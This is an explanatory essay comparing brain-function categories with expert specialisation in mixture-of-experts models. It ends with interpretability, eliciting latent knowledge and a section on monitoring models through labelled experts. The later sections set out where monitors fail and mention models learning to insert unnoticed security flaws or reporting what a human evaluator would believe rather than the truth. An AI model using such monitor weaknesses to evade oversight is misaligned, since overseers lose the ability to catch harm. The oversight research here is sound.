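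However, a category that doesn't depend on brain data can still fail behavioural tests. Vision scientists group illusions into those of size, contrast, orientation and texture. If "size illusion" named one process, people strongly deceived by one size illusion should tend to be deceived by the others, but susceptibility to different illusions correlates only weakly, even within a group. Researchers nevertheless looked for a basis for these illusions in the brain and reported a link to the surface area of primary visual cortex, which later work couldn't reproduce. The Big Five personality traits, by contrast, came from statistical analysis of thousands of people's answers, but they still don't map reliably onto brain structure.

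So a category may not hold up in psychology, and one that does may still have no neat counterpart in the brain. Specialists haven't agreed on how to tell whether a category has either problem. At a 2024 workshop on language and memory, Piai and colleagues asked the audience about two criteria for treating two functions as one: that they show overlapping brain activity, and that the same damage impairs both. Most respondents rejected each criterion, although much of the field's evidence is of these two kinds.

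### Predicting categories in new experiments

One way past the argument is to test which categories work on data that nobody used to build them. Varoquaux and colleagues combined 30 imaging studies, with 837 people and 196 experimental conditions. They described each condition with terms from an existing ontology, such as "faces", "left hand" or "calculation", and trained a program to predict the terms from brain activity. They then tested the program on three studies left out of the training, and repeated the process 100 times with different studies left out.

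The researchers' maps keep only locations that both respond to a concept and help predict it, which removes areas active in every visual task. The program did better than standard methods and recovered known regions for faces, places and words. It also found regions selective for human voices, although only one of the 30 studies included both voices and other sounds. It did badly on viewing digits, and the researchers discarded that map.

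This is good evidence for the categories they tested, but those were mostly things people see, hear or move. Too few studies shared terms for higher mental functions, and "language" was the only such label they added. The result is therefore not evidence for or against attention, memory and emotion as categories. The program also predicted better for new people in a familiar study than for a new study, so it had partly learned how particular laboratories run experiments.

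### Categories from 18,155 articles

Beam, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology*, tried to derive the categories themselves. They took 18,155 imaging articles, searched the text for 1,683 terms for mental functions and tasks, and assigned the reported locations of activity to 118 brain structures. For each pair of term and structure they calculated

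log [ p(term, structure) / (p(term) × p(structure)) ]

which is positive if the two appear in the same article more often than chance would predict. The fraction inside the brackets has the same form as the ratio for experts and subjects, with structures in place of experts.

They grouped structures with similar profiles into circuits, then chose terms to describe each circuit. The second step needed a different measure because the ratio favours rare terms. Suppose a structure appears in 20% of 10,000 articles. A term that occurs in only four articles, all of which report the structure, has a ratio of 5. A term that occurs in 1,000 articles, 400 of which report it, has a ratio of 2 but is based on far more evidence. For the left amygdala, none of the 25 terms with the highest ratios appeared in more than 0.2% of articles. They chose terms by correlation instead, which gave "fear", "emotion"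 and "memory".

With six groups, the resulting domains were memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language. Stanford HAI's *A Data-Driven Approach to Understanding How the Brain Works* (2022) points out that emotion is missing from this list. The memory domain, however, includes emotional terms and covers both the hippocampus and the amygdala. With eight domains, it splits into memory, centred on the hippocampus, and emotion, centred on the amygdala. With 22, memory divides again, into domains that include recall and encoding. Beam and colleagues say that no number is optimal, and they chose six partly because it was easier to interpret. Whether the brain appears to have a separate emotion system therefore depends partly on how many domains researchers choose.

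The team compared the six domains with two expert-made frameworks. One was the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which the US National Institute of Mental Health developed to organise research around basic functions such as responses to threat and reward. The other was the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the psychiatrists' handbook. For all three, they used the brain locations in unseen articles to predict which terms the text contained. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the data-driven domains scored 0.02 to 0.07 higher than RDoC and 0.03 to 0.11 higher than the DSM. When they used neural networks for the predictions, the advantage over both shrank and no longer met their strictest statistical standard.

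The gain is real but small, and the new framework had an advantage because Beam and colleagues built it to make such predictions, while the experts didn't design theirs for that purpose. The method also assigns each structure to exactly one circuit, so it can't discover that a region serves many functions. The terms still come from psychology, and if researchers always describe amygdala activity in terms of fear, the analysis will link the amygdala to fear. Grouping the terms without the brain locations gave domains more like the experts', so the locations did change the result, but they can't remove a bias that affects both the text and the choice of experiments.

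### A general factor for looking and pressing

In *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, Quah, Jo and colleagues (2025) used maps of whole-brain activity instead of lists of locations. They had 84 maps from 19 studies with 6,192 participants, and built their models on 37 of the maps. Some models grouped the maps by RDoC domain, and others let the data form the groups. They built each kind with and without a general factor for activity that most tasks share.

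RDoC's sensorimotor maps fell mainly into one data-driven group. Its "cognitive systems" maps spread over several, which suggests that "cognition" is too broad a category for a single brain system. On the maps the team had held back, the data-driven model with a general factor fitted best on four measures and tied with an RDoC model on a fifth. The data-driven model without a general factor did unexpectedly badly, and the researchers couldn't find out why. But it beat RDoC in a further test on 36 maps from another database, where a general factor made little sense. The two tests therefore support data-driven categories in general better than any one set of them. *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models*, by Quah, Pirzada and colleagues, reports a similar advantage for data-driven categories in data from individual people.

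The general factor in the 2025 study mostly covers visual and motor regions, and all but two of the 37 maps shared it. The two exceptions came from tasks in which people pressed a button after hearing a sound. In most of the other tasks, they responded to something they saw. Nearly all the tasks may share the factor simply because they involve looking at a screen and pressing a button. Studies of routing face a similar problem when an effect of the exam questions' format looks like a property of the experts.

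### Recording across the mouse brain

Imaging averages the activity of many thousands of neurons, so the overlap between functions could be an artefact of that averaging. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, instead recorded individual neurons in 279 brain areas while 139 mice did the same task (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*). A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse got water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one.

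How widely a signal spread depended on what it was about. Only 0.5% of neurons tracked which side the pattern appeared on, once the analysis held the mouse's choice and other variables constant. About 4% tracked the coming choice. Activity in 163 of 201 regions revealed the speed of the wheel, and activity in nearly all of them revealed whether the mouse had been right or wrong. Signals about the pattern reached the visual part of the thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and primary visual cortex after about 42, then appeared in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain at 100 to 120. Those early steps are close to the textbook account of a visual system, but the near-universal response to reward does not fit the idea of a "reward centre".

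But "reward" may be the wrong name for this signal. Mice lick when they get water, and activity across many regions rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with the licking. Meshulam and colleagues suspect that movement explains more of the signal than reward does. So single-neuron recordings don't remove the labelling problem, because the experimenter still decides what to call the event.

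The team also concludes that the recordings rule out the idea that a given behaviour depends on only a limited set of brain systems, but recordings alone can't establish this. Activity in a region may reflect a choice without contributing to it. In some earlier experiments, researchers silenced regions with choice-related activity and saw little change in what the animals did.

In principle, a brain's categories could also be impossible to detect in recordings. Suppose an animal lifts its right paw whenever an odd number of three neurons are active, and that all eight patterns of activity are equally common. An observer who recorded only one or two of the neurons could predict the paw's movement no better than chance. Ozkirli and colleagues extend the idea to 60 neurons, which have 2⁶⁰ possible patterns, and argue that some rules of this kind would be impossible to discover from any practical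 number of recordings. The mouse data count against this as a general description of brains, since in one session 68 neurons in a single hindbrain region were enough to predict the animal's choice well.

### Removing transistors one at a time

Neuroscientists can't check their methods' results against a correct account of how the brain works, because nobody has one. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods on a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors that was used in early Apple and Atari computers. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours.

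They removed one transistor at a time and recorded whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385, or 11%, stopped one or two games. By the reasoning usually applied to brain injuries, some of these transistors would be classed as specialised for Donkey Kong.

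The chip has no "Donkey Kong transistor". Its parts do simple jobs such as adding two digits, and every game uses them. Suppose a transistor handles the highest digit of an eight-digit binary sum, which matters only when the sum reaches 128. If Donkey Kong is the only game that adds such large numbers while starting up, removing the transistor stops only Donkey Kong. If another transistor matters only to Space Invaders, the two form a double dissociation, the pattern that neurologists trust most. Both observations are correct, but naming the transistors after the games would misdescribe what they do.

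An engineer can describe what these parts do in terms of the chip's registers, adders and instruction decoder, but a player who knows only the games has no words for these functions. An earlier analysis of the chip's wiring had sorted transistors into types, although physically they are all of one type, and recovered some real structure, including a group that stores digital states. It still fell far short of explaining how the processor works.

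The test is harsh in some ways. Starting a whole game is a crude measure, and Jonas and Kording accept that the removals would have been more informative with a program that repeated a single operation. They also accept that removing something larger, such as the separate graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of functions. Brains have many types of neuron and often survive the loss of a few, so the figures don't transfer to them, but the logical point does. If X fails without a part, that is evidence that X needs the part. To show that the part is for X, a researcher has to test many other tasks and preferably say what operation the part performs.

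### From brains to mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model avoids many of the practical problems of neuroscience. Its experts have clear boundaries, and researchers can record every number in the model, run the same text twice with identical settings, and remove one expert without changing the others. But the microprocessor offered the same access, and neuroscience's methods still led to misleading names for its parts, so better measurement doesn't ensure that the categories are right.

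An expert's exact boundaries can mislead, because engineers set them before training and a function need not fit inside one expert. Zhou's neuron study found partly different neurons for code and medicine within shared experts, and a function can also depend on several experts together. In this respect, an expert is less like a brain region than like a voxel, whose edges are set by the scanner.

Removing an expert also needs care, because different ways of doing it measure different things. In the toy layer from the first section, the experts' scores were 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the layer used the top two. If a researcher sets expert 2's output to zero, the layer loses that contribution and nothing replaces it. If the researcher instead stops the router from choosing expert 2, expert 3 takes its place, and the weights become 0.82 and 0.18. This second test measures how much better expert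 2 is than expert 3, so a small effect could mean that expert 2 does little or that expert 3 can do the same job. A similar problem arises when other regions take over from an injured part of the brain, but that involves relearning, while a router switches at once.

Poldrack's warning applies equally to experts. The OLMoE expert that received nearly all the arXiv tokens, for example, may still have processed mostly other text. Just as Beam's emotion domain depended on the number of groups, the categories found in a model depend on the size of the sparse autoencoder or the number of clusters into which researchers sort an expert's features.

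The reasons for specialisation carry over much less well between brains and models. Long connections take up space and energy in a brain, so neurons that exchange many signals do better close together, which helps to explain why brains have regions. Experts in a model's layer have no positions, so distance gives them no reason to specialise. Load balancing also pushes experts to be equally busy, whereas no comparable rule requires a brain's face area to be active when a person looks at a landscape. Weak subject specialisation in a model is therefore poor evidence about brains, and the brain's face area gives little reason to expect a biology expert in a model.

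Anderson's evolutionary argument for reuse doesn't transfer to AI models either. It depends on old circuits existing before new abilities, whereas most models start from random numbers and learn law, Java and grammar during the same training run. Upcycled models fit the argument better, because their experts begin as copies of a network that already has abilities. If experts in other models serve many functions, something else must explain it, such as narrow load balancing or a shortage of experts.

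Researchers can test such explanations directly in models. Qiu and colleagues changed how much text the balancing penalty covered, and the experts specialised more. Neuroscientists can't run the equivalent experiment to learn whether faces have their own brain region because of evolution, practice or the need to keep wiring short, since they can't remove any of these factors from human history.

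## Translating a model's concepts into human ones

An engineer could explain the adders and registers of the MOS 6502 processor to someone who knows only the games it runs. Some of a language model's unnamed categories may likewise need only a word and a good explanation. People might never understand others, however well they were explained. In supervising a model, people could learn to use only the categories they can understand.

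### Alien concepts

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) divides a model's concepts into those that people share and those they don't. People could learn some of the unshared concepts with effort or a good translation. The rest are alien concepts, which affect what the model does but can't be made understandable to people by any explanation.

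By this definition, one successful explanation shows that a concept isn't alien, but repeated failures can't show that it is, because a better explanation may still turn up. The usual tests don't help much either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and an intervention can make the model mistake one input for another. For example, copying activity from a French text into the processing of an English one might make the model continue in French. A researcher can't run these tests without knowing which inputs have the property, and nobody could know that for an alien concept.

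Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state a conjecture called Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything important to the behaviour of a system like this, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. In its weak form, people could understand most of the important behaviour under the same conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for either form and leave some of the terms undefined, though they draw an analogy with computers, any of which can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory.

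The analogy is not enough to support the conjecture. A person could do every multiplication in Kimi K2 by hand, which at one per second would take over a thousand years per token, and still not know why the model produced a particular word. Understanding that requires a shorter description of the computation, which may not exist.

### Adding with waves

A model's method can look strange until someone finds the right description of it. For example, in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small, single-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113, meaning that it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Clocks add in the same way, but modulo 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

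A pupil would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network instead represents each number by its position on several waves. For a wave that repeats k times over p numbers, let w = 2πk/p. The network has cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the number a, and the same for b. It combines them using a rule from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

There is a similar rule for the sine. From these the network gives every possible answer c the score

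Σ cos(w(a + b − c))

where the sum runs over the waves. For the correct answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every wave is at its peak.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2, and use the waves with k = 1 and k = 2:

| Possible answer | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

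With 113 possible answers, each wave gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's. Those two answers differ from wave to wave, so adding up the scores from about five waves gives the right answer clearly the highest total.

The vocabulary of school arithmetic doesn't describe this network's features. A feature that is high for 0, 1 and 6 and low for 3 and 4 can be described as a regular wave, but not as "even", "large" or "carry the one". Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the network as evidence that models can learn genuine algorithms.

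This case is favourable, though, because mathematicians have used waves in this way for two centuries and there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to check. Nobody has a ready-made theory for an expert that handles both markets and weather, or a complete list of the texts it might process.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a harder test, because the best programs play better than any person. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that people don't have, then tried to teach grandmasters those ideas.

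They treat a concept as a direction v in AlphaZero's internal numbers. If z⁺ stands for a case with the concept and z⁻ for one without it, v should satisfy

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

for all such pairs, while using as few of the internal numbers as possible. Usually a person has to say which cases have the concept. To avoid this, the researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with those that it considered and rejected, so the direction captures something about why it preferred them.

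This produces many directions, most of which are useless to a chess player. The 2025 journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, describes two filters. One keeps only concepts that another AI system can learn from examples, and the other keeps only concepts that contain information human games lack.

The four grandmasters who took part had each won a world title in classical, blitz or women's chess, according to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). Each player got 36 to 48 puzzles. They first solved some without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher at the end than at the start. Nobody named or defined the concepts for them, so if the players learned the concepts, they did so from examples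 alone.

The evidence for that is weak. If the puzzles were spread evenly over the three stages, each score is based on 12 to 16 puzzles, and one extra correct answer raises it by 6 to 8 percentage points. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, such as players who studied solutions to equally hard puzzles with no concept in common. The players may just have got used to the kind of position AlphaZero tends to choose, or the last puzzles may have been easier for them.

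The study also can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the filters removed any that another AI system couldn't learn. Hewitt and colleagues describe the remaining concepts as "alien, but learnable", which is a contradiction under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, so "unfamiliar" would be more accurate.

### New words for people and models

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will need new words for what models do, just as chess players needed "fork" and "pin". They assume that people and models divide up the world differently, even where both seem to have the same concept. For example, a neuron that tracks whether a review is favourable may not track exactly what people mean by "sentiment". A new name for what the neuron tracks would remind researchers that it could differ from the human concept.

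Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may be possible to describe anything by combining existing words, but they think the descriptions would be too long to use. A person who had to define a house whenever they mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats.

Their method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. Each training example has a request that includes the new word, a preferred response and a rejected one. The researchers tried this on Gemma, a Google model.

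One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Gemma never met the length limits in the tests with "ensure", but did so much more often with the new word. Another new word was used to request variety when Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without it, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having found a randomly chosen number, compared with 69% after ten random guesses. With the new word, its guesses were much more varied.

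Only the last experiment started from the model's own concept; in the other two, people taught the model a human one. Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-rated ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" this word, Gemma gave an effusive recipe. Asked for one that was "extremely not" this word, it refused on safety grounds, although the training had never included the negative. Over 50 samples each, Gemma rated the "extremely" answers 3.8 out of 5 on average and the "extremely not" answers 3.2.

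So the new word works in ordinary sentences, unlike a label on a neuron. But Gemma gives most answers a 4, and the researchers compare the two requests only with each other, not with one that uses the English word "good". Someone could also use the word without understanding it. A person who knows that it produces rich language and that its opposite produces refusals has learned two signs of Gemma's standard, but the word could still cover several unrelated preferences.

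### A test for missing concepts

Before coining a word, someone has to notice that one is missing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a test for missing concepts, based on contradictions between the concepts people already have. They illustrate it with a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and tracks the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles, which contradicts the traveller's expectation because the traveller lacks the concept of depth.

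The test takes two known concepts, A and B, and a feature X that a sparse autoencoder has found in the model. With s for the similarity between two directions, the three are "frustrated" if s(A, B) has the opposite sign to

s(A, X) × s(B, X)

The intuition is that if X goes with both A and B, then A and B should go with each other. Parisini and colleagues use three main examples:

| Task | Known concepts | Sign between them | Missing concept | Its signs with the two | Product |
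|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a location | Distances to the two poles | − | Depth | −, − | + |
| Detecting sarcasm | Positive and negative sentiment | − | Strength of sentiment | +, + | + |
| Telling gulls from terns | White upperparts, gull-like shape | + | Solid wing pattern | +, − | − |

When similarity was measured by the ordinary angle between directions, it didn't reliably distinguish a round Earth from a flat one in 50 simulations of each (p = 0.118). Parisini and colleagues therefore count two directions as similar if moving along either one changes the model's answer in the same way. This measure did detect the difference (p = 0.005). They average it over many inputs, which is essential because the three similarities among three directions can never have contradictory signs on a single input. There, the sign of each similarity depends only on whether each direction raises or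 lowers the answer.

For the sarcasm and bird tasks, the researchers trained models that had to reach their answer through human-chosen concepts. One version had only the two known concepts and another had all three. Frustration between the two known concepts was lower in the version with the third, with p = 0.0488 for each task. That is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the evidence is weaker still because the ten training runs behind it used overlapping parts of the same data.

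The experiments also started from concepts that the researchers already knew and had held back. They show that filling a known gap reduces the contradiction, but not yet whether the test can find a gap that nobody knew about. False alarms are likely, because the score uses the feature with the highest frustration in the autoencoder. Suppose A and B point 100 degrees apart, which makes their similarity slightly negative. A feature halfway between them is 50 degrees from each and has a similarity of 0.64 with both. That gives a frustration of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the feature may be just a blend of A and B. A larger autoencoder is more likely to contain such a feature.

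The test can miss real gaps too. On a flat Earth, depth is unrelated to the distance to either pole, so a traveller without the concept of depth would never encounter a contradiction. Likewise, a monitor that relies on human labels could lack an important concept while all its existing labels remained consistent.

### The guarded diamond

New words and better lists help only if researchers can connect them to the model correctly. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained why this is difficult in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows but doesn't show in its output.

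In the main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It plans its actions with a predictor, a network trained to forecast what the vault's cameras will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The forecast video looks fine to a person, but to forecast it accurately, the predictor may have had to infer that the diamond would be gone.

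People could train another network, a reporter, to read the predictor's internal numbers and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can check the answers only when they can tell what happened, and at least two kinds of reporter would pass:

| What happens | Reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge | Reporter that imitates a person watching the video |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
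| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief leaves a photograph | No | Yes |

They differ only in the last row, where a person would give the wrong answer. If the training data accidentally included such a case, it would penalise the honest translator.

The translator is also hard to specify, because the predictor may not have anything that corresponds to "the diamond". It might represent atoms, how light reflects from surfaces, or something people have no word for. Someone then has to work out which of the predictor's internal states count as the diamond being in the vault, a problem called ontology identification. A wrong match could go unnoticed for a long time, since a match to "the camera sees a diamond" would give the right answer as long as the camera works normally.

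### What a linear translation guarantees

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, approach the problem from the perspective of the person giving feedback. They describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. The developers could have credited the reward to grasping if they had known what the people believed.

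In the simplest version, a person judges by a list of features. The value of a behaviour is the strength of each feature times how much the person likes it, added up. But the person's rating depends on the features that they believe are present. One of Lang and Forré's examples is a child, Alice, who rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
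|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Alice's ratings of stories 2 and 4 are consistent only if non-linear telling is worth 2 and moral lessons −1. Her ratings of the other two stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. If these are the only features that matter to her, the four ratings are enough to predict her opinion of any other story.

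In another example, a person rates computer code and never notices security flaws. The column for flaws is all zeros, so the ratings are compatible with any value for flaws, including a positive one. A system trained on these ratings might learn to add flaws. Adding one piece of code in which the person notices the flaw removes the ambiguity, even if they miss flaws elsewhere. But this works only if the developers know what the person noticed in each case.

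Developers don't have anyone's real list of features, so Lang and Forré ask whether a model's internal features could replace it. For a behaviour x, let m(x) be the model's list of feature strengths and h(x) the person's. A linear translation is a fixed grid of numbers T for which

h(x) = T m(x)

holds for every possible behaviour. Each human feature must therefore be a weighted sum of the model's features, with the same weights every time.

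Suppose a model has one feature for whether a vault's front lock is shut and another for the back lock, each either 0 or 1. "Number of shut locks" has a linear translation because it is the sum of the two features. "Exactly one lock is shut" has no linear translation, because any weighted sum of the features must give the same total for the states (0, 0) and (1, 1) as for (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the human feature gives 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second. If the model also had a feature for "both locks are shut", the human feature would equal the sum of the two lock features minus twice that third feature. Having more features therefore makes a model easier to translate from, provided they are the right ones.

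The guarantee requires two more conditions. The same grid T must also translate the model's version of the person's beliefs into their actual beliefs, and the examples must be varied enough to rule out ambiguities like the one about security flaws. Then any weights on the model's features that reproduce the person's ratings will also give the right value to every behaviour, including those the person would misjudge.

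The theorem requires only that a translation T exists. Nobody has to find T or name any features, so the theorem can be useful even for unnamed categories. The guarantee would hold even if a model had alien concepts, as long as everything people care about had a translation. People would then have trained the model towards the right goal without understanding how it pursues that goal.

The conditions are demanding, and Lang and Forré present no experiments. They point to sparse autoencoders as evidence that linear translations exist. But the theorem requires an exact match, and autoencoders provide only an approximate one, especially for quantities the model represents as curves, such as the running character count.

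The belief condition is harder still. Lang and Forré suggest imitating a human evaluator's understanding by prompting the model, fine-tuning it or using an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid a reporter that imitates a person, but this proposal depends on an accurate imitation. If the imitation detected the photograph in front of the camera and the person didn't, the system would infer that the person likes photographs of diamonds.

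### Whether capable learners converge

Translation would be much easier if people and models formed the same concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect this. A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to predict what a gas in a tank will do, because the details of individual molecules soon stop mattering. Any learner that predicts well with limited memory should find those quantities, whatever it is made of. If concepts such as tree, diamond and promise summarize details in a similar way, a capable model should have them too.

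In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike, even between models trained on text and models trained on images. They gave pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether the same items were close neighbours in both. Better language models had more neighbours in common with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. The researchers left open whether the gap between that and 1 is noise or a real difference.

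This is evidence that models resemble each other, but not that they resemble people. All models could converge on one set of categories that people find strange. Where language models do share human concepts, they may have copied them from human writing, which would explain the match without natural abstractions.

AlphaZero avoids that problem because it was trained without human games. Thomas McGrath and colleagues still found human chess concepts in it, as The Decoder reported. During training, it learned the value of the pieces first, then basic opening knowledge in a burst. This is good evidence for convergence on some concepts, but the researchers were looking for human ones. The later study with the grandmasters looked for other concepts in AlphaZero and found candidates. The two results are compatible if learners converge on the basics of a field and diverge in its finer points.

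Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar division inside a single network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. Guessing alone gives 50% if a concept is present in half of the positions.

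They see this as drift towards alien representations, but there are more ordinary explanations. The deeper layers have to choose a move, much as the last layers of gpt-oss-20b seem to prepare the next words, and the network may no longer need to store the information about the centre once it has used it. The information could also still be there in a form the tests couldn't detect.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between models' concepts and human ones to grow. They argue that it seemed to shrink only because models were catching up with people, and that it will widen again for models that surpass people. They also point to adversarial examples, in which small and apparently meaningless changes to an input drastically change a model's response. These examples show that models are sensitive to things people can't make sense of. The argument from superhuman ability is weaker, because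 a system can outperform people by applying familiar concepts faster and more accurately, as a pocket calculator does.

The two sides make different predictions about chess programs as they get stronger. If convergence continues, human concepts should stay easy to read in the layers that matter most for choosing a move, and grandmasters should be able to learn the new concepts. If Hewitt and colleagues are right, both should become less true once programs are better than any person. Chess suits this test because programs already exist at every level and can be trained without human writing.

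## Monitoring a model through labelled parts

Developers have to supervise models now, without knowing how closely the models' concepts match their own. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides this work into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The monitor is often a second language model that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning. But according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps. With labelled experts and features, a monitor could also watch activity inside the model.

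### The argument from legible parts

The case for this kind of monitoring has three premises:

- When a model does something dangerous, particular parts of it become active.
- People can name what those parts handle.
- The names stay correct in situations that nobody has checked.

If all three hold, someone who watches the named parts should notice the danger.

The first premise is plausible when the danger is tied to a subject, because a model can't explain how to make a poison without using some chemistry. It is less plausible for conduct such as fraud. A model may need only finance, politeness and persuasion to talk a customer into a bad investment, and it needs all three to write an honest sales letter. Whether a letter is fraudulent depends partly on facts about the investment, which the model's parts may not reflect.

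Even a perfect match between experts and school subjects would solve only part of the problem. A chemistry expert would be active for both a pupil's homework and a poisoner's question. Its activity would help a monitor decide where to look more closely, but wouldn't distinguish the two requests.

Divergence from human categories weakens the second premise most. The third premise matters because researchers label parts using sample text, and a model in use processes text unlike the sample.

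### Readable and organised

People discussing monitoring often merge the claim that an observer can read a concept from the model's activity with the claim that the concept organises the model's parts, so that some parts handle it and others don't.

In the earlier example with biology articles and contracts, the second number in each hidden state indicated the subject, but the router did not use that number. A detector that checked its sign would identify the subject every time, while someone watching the experts would learn nothing about the subject.

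If a model's parts are divided by subject, their activity shows which subject the model is processing. For example, an expert that handles all of biology and nothing else is active exactly when the model is processing biology. But a detector that successfully identifies biology is no evidence that the model has a biology expert.

Real models show the same gap. Herbst and colleagues could often detect a concept, such as a LaTeX superscript, from a single neuron, but they conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than subjects. They also tested each neuron only on tokens that the router had already sent to its expert. A monitor that relied on one such neuron would miss the concept whenever the router did not send the token to that expert.

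A model may also make no use of a concept that an observer can read in its internal activity. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examines hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Detectors could find signs of hallucinations in the models' internal activity, but pushing the activity along the detected direction did not correct the answers in any of the seven models tested. This may not matter if the detector is used only as an alarm, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to change the model's behaviour.

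### Watching which experts are active

Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring as a future use of EMO, the model they trained to use a limited group of experts for each document. If the model answers a mathematics question while strongly activating experts associated with creative writing or low-quality web pages, the mismatch might deserve a closer look. For this use, the model's parts need to be organised as well as readable.

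Load balancing limits how much any single expert's activity can reveal about a rare subject. Suppose one token in 1,000 concerns a dangerous subject and one OLMoE expert processes all of those tokens. In a balanced layer, that expert still handles 12.5% of all tokens, so at most 0.8% of the tokens it processes concern the dangerous subject. In Kimi K2, where each expert handles about 2% of tokens, the figure is about 5%. A single expert is therefore a poor detector of rare subjects, however accurate its label. Combinations of experts can be active much less often than any one of them, which supports EMO's proposal to monitor groups.

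Mismatches will also have harmless causes. A word problem about a novelist's royalties could reasonably use experts for both mathematics and fiction. Branch-Train-MiX often sent school mathematics problems to its Code expert, so a monitor that checked for the Math expert would have raised false alarms.

Of the ways a model's divisions can differ from human subjects, a finer split is the easiest for this kind of monitor to handle. Someone has to group the experts for Java, Python and other languages under "programming", and the monitor will miss any they forget. Grouping experts doesn't work when the model's divisions cut across subjects, because an expert for closing brackets, for example, is as active on harmless formulas as on dangerous ones.

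Bundles are more misleading because their labels look usable. If an expert handles both C preprocessor directives and spices, but its label mentions only the first, a curry recipe triggers the alarm for programming. Missing actual code is a worse error, and a reviewer who has learned that the alarm usually means curry may dismiss it when it means code. If the expert handles an unnamed category, the reviewer can see that it is active but can't tell whether that is a concern.

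A monitor could work without labels for individual experts by learning which overall patterns of expert use are normal and flagging the rest. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the set of experts a token uses, or its path through the layers, may be easier to interpret than single experts. But a classifier trained on whole patterns detects a concept in the model's activity and no longer depends on labelled parts.

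### What an average label would catch

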